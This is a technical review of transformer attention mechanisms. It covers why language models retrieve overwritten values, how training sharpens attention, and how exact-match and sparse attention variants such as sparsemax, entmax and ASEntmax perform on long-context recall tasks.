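To find the cause of the errors in Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues took 120 prompts the model had failed and renamed the variable in all the earlier assignments. The numbers stayed on the same lines, but only the current assignment still matched the question, and the model now answered correctly. They then copied parts of the successful computation into the failed one. Copying the keys of the old assignments closed 49% of the gap in how strongly the two runs favoured the current value over the old one, while copying the key of the current assignment made things worse. The errors therefore came largely from old assignments that matched the question too well.

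In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, one head gave the current assignment 75% of the weight on average when the model answered correctly. When the model answered with an old value, the head gave the current assignment 40% and the old ones a combined 60%, and the current assignment's score was on average only 0.26 below that of the highest-scoring old one. This is nearly the tie from the first section, in which softmax blended three assignments to x.

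Many old values can together outweigh the current one, even when it scores clearly higher than each of them. If the current value scores 3 higher than each old one, it gets 95% of the attention weight that goes to matches when there is one old value, 72% when there are eight, 24% when there are 64 and 7% when there are 256.

Guo and colleagues use a single rotating component that repeats every 10 positions to illustrate why rotary encoding doesn't guarantee such a lead. If the current value is 1 position back and the old one is 5 back, the current value is favoured by about 6 to 1. Moving both values 5 positions farther back reverses the odds, although their order is the same. Real heads combine many components, but Guo and colleagues proved that rotary encoding alone still can't provide a fixed lead at every placement.

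When a model wrongly answers with an old value, its internal state still contains the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal vector at the point where it answers. In these failures, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the figure was 3% to 6%. We would expect this if attention returned a blend that still contained the current value.

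The results for attention weights are less consistent across models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of weight on old values was 19 percentage points higher in failures than in correct answers, after adjusting for prompt length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about 1 point and not distinguishable from zero.

Changing the attention nevertheless corrected many of both models' errors. Guo and colleagues raised the scores of the current value's positions in selected heads and lowered those of the old values' positions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 38% to 69% in Qwen2.5-7B, and neither model got a previously correct answer wrong. A separate program identified the current value, so this is evidence about the cause of the errors more than a general remedy. The same kind of change raised accuracy by only about one point in Qwen2.5-14B.

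### When the nearest mention is the wrong one

Some old-value errors come from attending to a mention of the old value that is too close to the question. In one dialogue from the study, a user chooses "visual" as a learning style and later changes it to "reading". Just before the question, the user mentions that "visual" is no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

Guo and colleagues measured the effect of distance by changing only the position of this kind of reminder. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 15% of dialogues when the reminder was far from the question and in 37% when it was near. GPT-4o never gave an old value.

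Preferring the closest match would not by itself prevent this error, because if a head's query matches every mention of the learning style, the closest match is the reminder. The keys first have to distinguish an update from a mere mention, just as a flip-flop model has to distinguish a write from an ignored bit.

The studies also disagree about which old values models tend to return. Chattaraj and Raj found that models leaned toward early values when there were few assignments. Guo and colleagues found that errors favoured recent values in tests without a late reminder. With four old values, 81% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors were the most recent of the four, compared with 25% expected from random choice. A model can therefore prefer recent positions, but too weakly to single out the last one.

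### Errors with other causes

A model can score low on a test of changing values because it chose an older match or because it gave no value at all. In the study by Chattaraj and Raj, 56% of the errors on last values were earlier values from the right category, and 43% were failures to give any value. The models hardly ever confused categories or invented values.

Accuracy also depends on how many answers a model has to give. Wang and Sun kept the list the same and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and got less than 5% right with all 46. The old values were the same in both cases, so they alone can't explain the drop. In another test, they made each value longer by joining several words. With ten words per value, every model's accuracy was below 40%, although each category had only 20 values. The models in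 this test also had to copy a long string correctly, which is a separate difficulty from finding it.

Guo and colleagues also checked three public benchmarks. Only 1.4% of the errors on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, were earlier states of the item being tracked, compared with 26% on a test of tracking the contents of boxes. In the variable-tracking task in RULER, a long-context benchmark, models follow chains of variables that refer to one another, and almost all failures included variables from the wrong chain. Tan and colleagues had cited their softmax model's poor result on this task as consistent with their recall experiment, but the result is weak evidence about how models handle overwritten values.

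The hardest test in the study by Guo and colleagues requires more than one lookup. The model reads a log of 2,048 operations that move parcels between 16 slots, then has to say which parcel is in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though another nine of Claude's answers were cut off at the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when they were given the final state directly.

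In these logs, the latest operation on a slot shows only which slot the parcel came from. The model then has to find the last operation on that slot before this one, and so on. If every operation moves parcels among four slots, as in one published example, tracing a parcel back to the start takes about 512 lookups.

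## How transformers learn to attend to one position

A softmax head can attend almost entirely to one position if its scores are far enough apart. Training by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, tends to push the scores apart, but this alone doesn't make a head favor the latest match.

### Growing weights make attention sharper

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They treated the model's weights as one vector and found that its length grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while its direction soon changed very little. The weights of smaller language models also grew.

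Larger weights make attention sharper. Doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples every score, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. Merrill and colleagues proved that if all weights keep growing at the same rate, a transformer approaches a limit in which every head uses average-hard attention.

One way to test how close trained models come to this limit is to multiply all their weights by 1,000 and measure how much their internal vectors change direction. The cosine similarity between the original and new vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was at least 0.9 in the final layers of T5 and XLNet and 0.65 in that of RoBERTa. In untrained versions of these models it was near 0, except for T5. The small language models reached 1.00. In those trained on newspaper text, most heads learned either to attend to about one position or to spread their weight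 evenly over all visible positions.

The square-root growth has a simple geometric explanation. Late in T5's training, each update was almost perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras, an update $\delta_t$ then lengthens the vector $\theta_t$ according to

$$\|\theta_{t+1}\|^2 \approx \|\theta_t\|^2 + \|\delta_t\|^2$$

If the updates have roughly constant size, the squared length grows in proportion to the number of steps. Weight decay works against this growth. In preliminary experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that strong weight decay could stop the growth but the usual settings did not.

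Real models stop training long before the limit, as the modest average spread of scores in Gemma 2B shows. Growing weights, like a lower temperature, can make a head concentrate on the wrong match. Suppose that in the running example x=3 scores 4.02, x=5 scores 4.00 and x=2 scores 3.99, so softmax blends them almost equally. If the query and key matrices each grow tenfold, the scores become 402, 400 and 399, and the head gives 84% of its attention to x=3, the oldest value.

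### Selection by the largest margin

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, worked out which token a head learns to select. Their model, a single head with one trainable query vector $p$, predicts a label $Y$ of +1 or −1. They fix the vector $v$ that turns the head's output into a prediction, so each token $x_t$ has a fixed usefulness, $Y\,v\cdot x_t$, which measures how good the prediction would be if the head read only that token.

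If one token is more useful than the rest, giving it more weight reduces the error. Softmax never gives it all the weight, so a longer $p$ can always reduce the error a little more. The length of $p$ therefore grows without limit, and only its direction settles. Under the right conditions, that direction is the solution of

$$\min_p \|p\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p\cdot(k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every other token } t$$

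with one such set of constraints for each training input. Of all query vectors that put the best token's score at least 1 ahead, this is the shortest. Equivalently, among query vectors of a given length, it produces the largest gap in the worst case. A support vector machine, a classic method for separating two groups of points, solves the same kind of problem.

In one of their examples, the best token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the other two have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The maximum-margin direction is (−0.1, 1). With a query of length 5 in this direction, the best token scores at least 5.0 higher than the others and gets 99% of the attention weight. The direction (1, 1.2) also ranks the best token first, but with a query of the same length, that token scores only 0.3 higher than the second and gets 57% of the weight.

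Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that $p$ grows without limit from any starting point if all tokens other than the best one are equally useful. Their proof that its direction converges to the best solution also requires that there be just one training input. In general, $p$ may settle on a locally optimal token, which is more useful than its closest competitors but not necessarily the most useful one, so a head can attend sharply to a token that isn't the best one. When $v$ and $p$ are both trainable, their theorems describe the best solutions under a limit on the weights' size, not the path gradient descent takes.

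They also trained an image transformer for 400 epochs. Its attention concentrated on fewer parts of the image as the attention weights grew, which the theory predicts.

Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) lets the token vectors change during training, but its analysis of how the query vector develops assumes exactly one relevant token in each sequence. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) study a retrieval task in which the model must find the one earlier vector correlated with the query and output the vector after it. All vectors are random, so the model can't memorise pairs.

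Transformers learned this task with two heads in successive layers, one that reads the previous position and one that finds the match. Both heads formed when the error dropped sharply. In a simplified attention model, Gonon and colleagues proved that the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of training steps while their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. The proof covers only training runs that reach nearly zero error and meet several technical conditions. At this rate of growth, doubling the size of the weights requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

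None of these results covers a choice among three assignments to x. If the three keys are identical, the difference between any two of them is zero, so the constraint requires 0 to be at least 1, and no query vector can satisfy it however long training continues. The keys must first encode something about the order of the assignments.

### Sharp attention that the task does not require

A head may also become sharp when averaging would work equally well. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a simplified head that learns its scores and values together. The head only has to make the weighted average of its values point in a given direction, which it could do with any distribution of weight. They proved that if the weight starts out evenly spread, training still moves all of it to one position in the limit.

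The cause is a feedback loop. Let $u_j$ measure how useful the value at position $j$ is, and let $\bar u$ be the average usefulness under the current attention weights. During training, these quantities change at the rates

$$\dot u_j \propto \alpha_j, \qquad \dot s_j \propto \alpha_j\,(u_j - \bar u)$$

Suppose two positions start with equal attention weight and usefulness of 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.15, so training raises the first position's attention score and lowers the second's. The first position now has more weight, so its value also improves faster, which widens the gap between them.

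The head ends up attending to the position whose value happened to be most useful at the start of training, which need not be a recent one. Varre and colleagues suggest that this loop helps explain attention sinks, positions (often the first) that receive most of a head's attention weight. When they compared softmax with two alternatives on a copying task, a sink appeared only with softmax. However, their theorem treats the values at different positions as independent, whereas a real head computes them all with one shared matrix.

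### Learning a distance or learning a place

How positions are encoded affects which rule a head learns from short inputs. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a single head on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of steps before the query. When the target was one step back, the head with rotary encoding was still 83% accurate on sequences of 48 tokens. With a learned vector for each absolute position, accuracy fell to about 7% as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

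With learned absolute positions, training never adjusts the vector for position 30 because no training sequence reaches that position. The head still attends most to a position between 1 and 16. Stretching or rescaling the table of position vectors after training did not help.

With rotary encoding, the score depends on the contents and the offset $j-i$, so a preference for "three steps back" applies at every length. Singh and colleagues found that the trained queries and keys share a common direction, with the queries rotated by the target distance $K$. Averaged over contents, the score is then proportional to

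$$\sum_m w_m \cos\big((j-i+K)\,\theta_m\big)$$

where the $\theta_m$ are the encoding's frequencies and the $w_m$ are nonnegative weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the key is exactly $K$ steps back. The head selected the right offset at every length tested, but its weight on that position shrank because of dispersion. For targets three steps back, their fitted curve gives the target 69% of the weight at 48 tokens.

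The result also held in a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer. On sequences of 48 tokens, accuracy was 100% with rotary encoding and 37% with learned absolute positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that rotary encoding generalised poorly on a wider range of tasks. The two findings are compatible because a model can apply the same rule at new lengths while giving less attention weight to the position the rule selects.

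A first layer that has to bring a variable's name and number together can do so by attending at a fixed distance. But the latest match can be at any distance, so a head has to find it by its content. Singh and colleagues leave open how their account extends to such heads.

### Why hard selection gives training nothing to work with

If the aim is to read one position, the obvious step is to use hard attention during training too. But training needs to know how a small change in each score would change the output. For softmax at temperature 1, the answer is

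$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(v_j - \text{output})$$

In the running example, the output is 3.34 and x=2 has a weight of 0.329, so raising its score by 0.1 lowers the output by about 0.04. Training can use this gradient to move the output toward the right answer. Under hard attention, a small change in a score has no effect unless it changes which position has the highest score, in which case the output jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Very sharp softmax attention has nearly the same problem, because the selected value nearly equals the output and all other weights are close to zero.

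One remedy is to choose a position at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, and train on the average error over these choices. This average changes smoothly with the scores. Suppose the three assignments to x each have a probability of one third, and the error is 0 for x=2 and 1 for the other two. When the head draws x=3, training lowers that score and raises the scores of x=5 and x=2. When it draws x=2, the scores stay the same. Over many draws, only the score of x=2 rises overall. But the method is noisy. With 1,000 equally likely positions, the head draws the right one on average only once in 1,000 attempts.

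*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) compared this kind of training with soft attention. Each input had five small images, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label. One network assigned attention weights to the images. In the soft version, a second network classified a weighted blend of the images. In the hard version, it classified each image separately and the errors were combined into an average that random sampling can estimate.

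Soft attention learned quickly at first, but its classifier could learn to recognise a faint car in a blend of images. The error then approached zero while attention was still spread across the images, so training stopped sharpening it. The hard version learned slowly because four fifths of its classifier's early training came from images unrelated to the label. Its attention eventually put most of the probability on one image, although sometimes the wrong one.

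A third method classified every image and averaged the probabilities instead of the errors. It produced confident attention and labels, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many possible choices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore propose a hybrid that combines the advantages of the different losses.

Another remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard step to compute the output but the slope of a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. This provides a gradient for training, although it is that of a slightly different network. Gradual hardening instead starts with a soft rule and brings it closer to a hard one as training proceeds.

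### Attention as a dictionary lookup

In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Moritz Brösamle combined these last two remedies to train a particularly strict kind of hard attention. Each query and key is a string of binary components, each +1 or −1. A head returns the value at the latest earlier position whose key equals the query in every component:

$$\text{output}_i = v_\ell, \qquad \ell = \max\{\,j < i : k_j = q_i\,\}$$

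If no key matches, it returns zeros, so a query about the unassigned variable w gets 0, whereas rightmost-hard attention returned 2.

When the model generates text, each head can store its keys and values in a dictionary, a data structure that finds an entry directly from its key. At each position, the head looks up the query and then stores that position's key and value, replacing any earlier value under the same key. After "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2", the dictionary contains x=2, y=7 and z=1. A softmax head would store all five assignments and compare the query with each one.

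Keys with 64 binary components can take about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ values, so the dictionary can keep growing as long as new keys appear. It can also be stored in a computer's main memory instead of the scarcer memory of its graphics processor. In Brösamle's tests, the time per generated token stayed constant as the text grew, until the table was nearly full.

### A transformer and a computer that can simulate each other

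Li, Svete and colleagues had already shown that rightmost-hard attention with a chain of thought can simulate a random-access computer. Brösamle proved that exact matching is enough for this simulation. For a computer with $w$-bit numbers, the construction uses $2w+6$ layers with three heads each, and vectors with $9w+62$ components. For 20-bit numbers, that is 46 layers and 242 components.

The first $w+1$ layers gather the bits of the addresses and values in the text. Two layers look up the numbers that the current instruction uses, and another $w+1$ layers do the arithmetic. The last two layers assemble the result and write it out one symbol at a time. The number of tokens grows in proportion to $w$ times the number of steps the program takes plus the length of its output.

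The simulation in the opposite direction is new. A random-access computer can run an exact-match transformer with $N$ parameters in a number of steps per token proportional to $N$, however long the text already is. The proof stores each dictionary as a binary tree, in which each component of the query selects one of two branches. A 64-component lookup therefore follows 64 branches whether the tree has ten entries or a million. Memory grows with the number of different keys, so assigning a value to x a thousand times uses only one entry.

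This efficient simulation depends on exact matching. Under rightmost-hard attention, the computer would have to find the key with the highest score, and no known exact method does this at comparable speed. Like the earlier simulation, the proof in the forward direction shows only that suitable weights exist.

### From soft matching to exact matching

To train such models, Brösamle uses a straight-through estimator for the binary components and a version of stick-breaking attention for the lookup. The match probability is

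$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(q_i\cdot k_j - c)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $c$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ controls sharpness. For binary vectors with 64 components, the dot product is 64 if all components agree, 62 if 63 agree, and 0 if half agree. Training first raises the threshold to 63 and then raises $\lambda$ from 0.125 to 10. The match probabilities change as follows:

| Stage | $c$ | $\lambda$ | All 64 agree | 63 agree | 32 agree |
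|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.125 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.5 |
| Threshold raised | 63 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| End | 63 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |

At the start of training, near matches count almost as much as exact ones, so the head can learn roughly which positions to attend to. By the end, a single wrong component rules a position out, and the model can switch to dictionary lookups with almost no change in its output.

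Brösamle also trained a language model of 77 million parameters with exact matching from the first step, instead of using the gradual schedule. Two codes with random, independent components would agree completely only once in $2^{64}$ cases, and no query ever found a match, so the model in effect trained without attention. Its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5.50, compared with 3.54 for the gradual schedule.

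The standard method never uses a $\lambda$ above 2 to compute gradients, even when the output uses a higher one, because at $\lambda = 10$ the match probability of an exact match is so close to 1 that its slope is about 460 times smaller than at $\lambda = 2$. The second experiment removed this cap. The gradients for queries and keys vanished late in training, and the loss ended at 3.67.

### Trained on 8 pairs, tested on 4,096

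The first test was a recall task. Each input lists pairs of tokens, a name and a value, then repeats the names in random order, and the model has to give the value for each name. The models had two layers with one head each. Three exact-match models trained only on inputs with 8 pairs were between 99.58% and 99.73% accurate on inputs with 4,096 pairs, which are more than 12,000 tokens long.

Softmax models also solved the task up to 4,096 pairs, but they trained on progressively longer lists, so the comparison doesn't show how far they would generalise from 8 pairs. They needed this progression, as they had not learned the task after 100,000 steps when Brösamle trained them directly on lists of 4 pairs. Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention with a fixed-size memory, failed once the lists became too long for its memory.

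The exact-match models solved the task with the same two steps Gonon and colleagues observed. The first layer copies each name to the value just after it. The second layer matches each repeated name to the value that carries that name. At 4,096 pairs, more than 99% of the lookups went to the right value.

Ordinary stick-breaking models trained on 8 pairs did much worse on long lists. The three models scored 6%, 98% and 94% at 512 pairs, and 0%, 23% and 9% at 4,096 pairs. To test whether leakage was the cause, Brösamle set every match probability below 0.1 to zero without retraining. All three models then exceeded 90% at 4,096 pairs, so leakage had caused most of their errors.

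Another test gave each of 64 names four different values, at random places in the list. Training had never included a name with more than one value. The table shows how much probability the models gave to each kind of answer:

| Model | Latest value | Three older values together | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Softmax | 0.528 | 0.214 | 0.258 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.233 | 0.390 | 0.377 |

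Here, as in the first section, the training data don't determine what to do when x has several values. The softmax model somewhat preferred the latest value, but not reliably. The exact-match model didn't have to learn this preference, because each new value overwrites the last.

The training method is fragile even on this small task. With a common schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, one of three models scored 0.05% at 4,096 pairs, while the other two scored over 97%. All three succeeded when the learning rate dropped before the final stage of hardening.

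### Language models with exact matching

Brösamle also trained language models with 29 million to 834 million parameters on educational web pages. The table shows their loss, and the estimated size of a softmax model that would do as well as the exact-match one:

| Parameters | Softmax | Gated DeltaNet | Exact match | Equivalent softmax model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million | 3.751 | 3.664 | 4.345 | below the sizes tested |
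| 77 million | 3.256 | 3.200 | 3.545 | 44 million |
| 309 million | 2.759 | 2.735 | 2.945 | 174 million |
| 834 million | 2.506 | 2.492 | 2.657 | 456 million |

At 77 million parameters and above, exact-match models do only as well as softmax models 55% to 57% their size. A 77-million-parameter model with ordinary stick-breaking attention, which also prefers the latest match, reached a loss of 3.189, slightly better than softmax. The exact-match models' disadvantage therefore comes from the binary codes, the exact matching or the training method, not from the preference for the latest match.

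Exact matching did better on recall over long distances. One test used rare two-token phrases that occur twice in a document, and measured how much the first occurrence helped the model predict the second token of the repeat. When the two occurrences were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens apart, the first lowered the loss by 2.1 for the largest exact-match model and by 0.7 for gated DeltaNet. Softmax was clearly better than both.

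In another test, the models had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a text that otherwise repeated the same few sentences. The largest exact-match model found it in 93% of texts with 2,000 tokens and 89% of texts with 64,000, while gated DeltaNet fell from 99% to 10%. The repetition suited the dictionary unusually well because, after 21 repetitions of the filler, every new entry was identical to the one it replaced, so more filler left the dictionary unchanged. When Brösamle hid the number in ordinary essays instead, the exact-match model rarely found it, and gated DeltaNet found it more often.

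In the largest model, 56 of the 576 heads never found a matching key in the test texts. More training on longer texts left recall over short distances unchanged and made recall over long distances worse, although the same training helped the other two architectures.

Longer training caused a similar problem. When Brösamle trained the 77-million-parameter models on five times as many tokens, the exact-match model's loss fell from 3.545 to 3.452, but the model became worse at recalling rare phrases at every distance. The softmax and gated DeltaNet models improved on both measures.

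## Sparse attention: exact zeros and selected blocks

Exact-match attention puts all its weight on one position, which makes it hard to train. Sparse attention can spread weight over several positions while giving none to most of the input. The term covers two methods. One compares the query with every visible key, then gives low-scoring positions a weight of exactly zero. The other first selects a small part of the input and compares the query only with the keys in that part. Exact zeros counter dispersion but save little computation by themselves, while skipping positions is mainly a way to save computation.

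### Sparsemax and entmax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced the exponential in softmax with a subtraction. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold $\theta$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\; s_j - \theta)$$

The threshold is the one value that makes the weights sum to one. Entmax is a family of rules that includes both softmax and sparsemax. It has a parameter, written $r$ here because $\alpha$ already stands for attention weights:

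$$\alpha_j = \max\big(0,\; (r-1)\,s_j - \theta\big)^{1/(r-1)}$$

At $r = 2$ this is sparsemax, and as $r$ approaches 1 it becomes softmax. A common choice in between is $r = 1.5$, which halves the scores, subtracts the threshold and squares the result.

Suppose three positions score 1, 0.6 and −1. If only the first two get weight under sparsemax, then $(1-\theta) + (0.6-\theta) = 1$, so $\theta = 0.3$. The third score is below 0.3, so its weight is indeed zero. For entmax with $r = 1.5$, the threshold is −0.3, and the first two weights are $(0.5+0.3)^2$ and $(0.3+0.3)^2$.

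| Rule | Score 1 | Score 0.6 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 |
| Entmax, $r = 1.5$ | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Adding 999 more positions that score −1 lowers the top softmax weight from 0.554 to 0.007. The sparsemax and entmax weights don't change, because a new position gets weight only if it scores above 0.3 under sparsemax or −0.6 under entmax.

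Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, worked out how large a lead is enough. If $k$ matches have equal scores and lead all other positions by at least

$$\frac{1}{(r-1)\,k^{\,r-1}}$$

then each match gets $1/k$ of the weight and everything else gets zero, however long the input is. With $r = 1.5$, a single match needs a lead of 2. A softmax head needs a lead of 16.8 to put 95% of its weight on one position out of a million.

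A smaller lead still limits dispersion. Their derivation implies that a single match with a lead of $g$ keeps at least $((r-1)\,g)^{1/(r-1)}$ of the weight. With $r = 1.5$ and a lead of 1, this minimum is 25%, even if every other position also gets some weight.

For the same reason, one symbol can affect the output noticeably however long the input is. If a sparsemax head scores each match 0.5 above everything else, and the values are 1 at matches and 0 elsewhere, then on a long input the output is about 0.5 with one match and exactly 1 with two. Under softmax at a fixed temperature, both outputs approach zero as the input grows, so their difference does too.

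These guarantees require non-matches to score below the threshold. The longer the input, the more likely some non-match is to score above it by chance and take weight from the match.

### Trained on 64 tokens, tested on 65,536

A fixed rule can also ignore too much. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the highest and lowest grows roughly like $2\sqrt{2\log n}$, which is 5.8 for 64 positions and 9.4 for 65,536. More and more of the relevant positions may then fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by

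$$\delta + \beta\,(\log n)^{\gamma}$$

before applying entmax. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the vector at the query's position. A positive $\gamma$ makes attention sharper as the input grows, and a negative one makes it softer. They call the method adaptive-scalable entmax, or ASEntmax.

The evidence for this particular formula is modest. In a language model with 120 million parameters, each head learned a separate multiplier for every length. The multipliers differed widely between heads, and the formula explained only 17% of their variance, compared with 12% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted far worse. Nakanishi had found a close logarithmic fit, but with multipliers that all heads shared.

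Their main test is a recall task. The input contains many key-value pairs, with two tokens in each key and two in each value, followed by four keys whose values the model has to output. The models had four layers and trained on inputs of 32 to 64 tokens. Half of their heads used ALiBi, the fixed penalty on distance, and the other half had no positional encoding. The table shows the percentage of inputs for which the model got all four values right.

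| Rule | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| Softmax with adaptive scaling | 98.7 | 85.2 | 21.7 |
| Entmax, $r = 1.5$ | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax, $r = 1.5$ | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 |
| Stick-breaking | 94.6 | 12.4 | 0 |

ASEntmax still works at about a thousand times the training length. Neither exact zeros nor adaptive scaling explains this alone, since plain entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, and softmax with the same scaling fell to 21.7%. The stick-breaking result fits the leakage calculated earlier, since tens of thousands of positions separate the query from a pair near the start of the longest inputs.

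The result also depends heavily on the positional encoding. At 256 tokens, four times the training length, ASEntmax scored 0.8% with rotary encoding and 0% with no positional encoding in any head. The figures are best cases because Vasylenko and colleagues report the best model from several random seeds and learning rates, and mostly chose checkpoints by accuracy at eight times the training length.

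The rules rank differently on other tasks. The models in the next table trained on at most 64 tokens, or 16 items for the maximum task.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence, 256 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Sort a sequence, 256 | 0 | 0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |
| Copy a sequence, 4,096 | 85.5 | 95.8 | 0 | 86.6 |
| Find the maximum, 4,096 | 24.1 | 44.7 | 36.8 | 62.7 |

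Copying shows that too much sparsity can hurt accuracy. Plain entmax had already fallen to 0.2% accuracy at 1,024 tokens. ASEntmax learned negative values of $\gamma$ in every head on this task, so its attention became softer on longer inputs. Softmax's 0% scores on sorting are partly due to the positional encoding. Without positional encoding, softmax sorted 97.6% of sequences of 128 tokens and 46.6% of those with 256. No attention rule could sort sequences of 512 tokens.

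Finding the maximum needs very sharp attention, and raising $r$ helped up to a point. Plain entmax reached 53.4% with $r = 16$, but only 28.1% with $r = 64$. Vasylenko and colleagues explain that if $r$ is too large, the weights can collapse onto a single position and the gradient vanishes. Positions with zero weight have a related problem at any $r$ above 1. Martins and Astudillo's formula for the sparsemax gradient implies that a small change in such a position's score doesn't affect the output, so training provides no direct signal to raise that score. ASEntmax needed $\gamma$ set to 3 by hand to reach 62.7%. With $\gamma$ at 1 or 4, accuracy was about 45%.

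Vasylenko and colleagues also trained language models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. On short benchmarks, all the rules did about equally well. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the ASEntmax model found a planted fact 97.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Scalable-Softmax, 1.2% for plain entmax and 0.8% for softmax. On a harder version with 8,000 tokens, ASEntmax scored only 25.4%, still the best of the four.

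Plain entmax did well at predicting text. On scientific papers of 16,000 tokens, its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 10.07, close to ASEntmax's 10.01 and well below softmax's 12.71. So zeros alone helped these models predict long texts, but didn't help them find one fact in the longest ones.

The ranking changed again with rotary encoding. After the researchers increased the encoding's base, which slows its rotations, plain entmax found every planted fact at 16,000 tokens and scored 32.4% on the harder version at 8,000. ASEntmax scored 94.0% and 7.2%. But increasing the base made all the models worse at ordinary short texts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, plain entmax's score fell from 31.1% to 20.3%.

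### Tied matches still share the weight

Sparse attention doesn't favour the closest match. Martins and Astudillo proved that reordering the scores reorders the softmax and sparsemax weights in the same way, so two equal scores get equal weights wherever they are in the sequence.

In "x=3, y=7, x=5, z=1, x=2, x?", the three assignments to x score 4, and y and z score 0. With $r = 1.5$, three tied matches need a lead of only 1.15 to take all the weight, so each assignment to x gets exactly one third and y and z get zero. The output is the average of the three values of x, 3.33, the same as under average-hard attention. Softmax approaches this value only as the temperature goes to zero, but sparsemax reaches it at an ordinary temperature.

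Exact zeros make a penalty on distance more effective. Earlier, softmax with a penalty of 1 per step returned 2.36 for x and 5.22 for y, when the right answers were 2 and 7. Sparsemax gives the top-scoring position all the weight if its lead is at least 1. In the query about x, x=2 scores 3 after the penalty and the next-best position scores 1, so sparsemax returns exactly 2. In the query about y, y=7 scores 0 and the next-best position scores −1, so sparsemax returns exactly 7.

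The same combination can also give the only match a weight of exactly zero. Under sparsemax, this happens if the only assignment to y is six or more steps back and everything closer is a non-match. Softmax would still give the match a small weight, which a later layer might be able to use.

Results on flip-flop strings, in which a model has to return the most recently written bit, show how much ALiBi's distance penalty contributes. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 64 symbols. When half the heads used ALiBi, softmax, Scalable-Softmax, entmax and ASEntmax made no errors on strings with many writes, at lengths up to 4,096 symbols. With rotary encoding, ASEntmax scored 100% at 256 symbols and softmax scored 62.2%, but both were close to chance at 512.

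On strings with few writes, using ALiBi in all or half of the heads kept accuracy above 99% up to 32,768 symbols, with or without exact zeros. Liu and colleagues would still count 99% accuracy as a failure. ALiBi's preference for nearby positions made a large difference here, and the zeros made little.

### When nothing matches

Entmax weights also have to sum to one, so a head always returns something. For a query about w, which the input never assigns, all five positions score 0 and the output is 3.6, the same as under softmax.

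*Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats both cases as faults of the same mechanism. The paper uses "overload" for when many tokens get similarly high weights and their contents blur, as with the three values of x. It uses "underload" for when no token is relevant, as with w, which often produces an attention sink at the first token.

Their remedy for underload, Elastic-Softmax, subtracts a small amount from each softmax weight and sets negative results to zero:

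$$\alpha_{ij} = \max\!\left(0,\; \text{softmax}_{ij} + \frac{o}{i}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the number of visible positions and $o$ is an offset that each head learns, starting at −1. At this starting value, only positions with above-average weight keep any. With five visible positions, the head subtracts 0.2 from each weight. For w, every weight is 0.2, so the output is 0. For x, each of the three assignments keeps 0.129, so the rule doesn't resolve the tie.

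To address overload, Fu and colleagues combine rotary encoding with a learned bias for each distance up to 512 tokens. In models trained on 512 tokens, perplexity worsened less at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens than in a standard transformer. Most of this improvement came from the biases, and removing them made perplexity much worse at these lengths.

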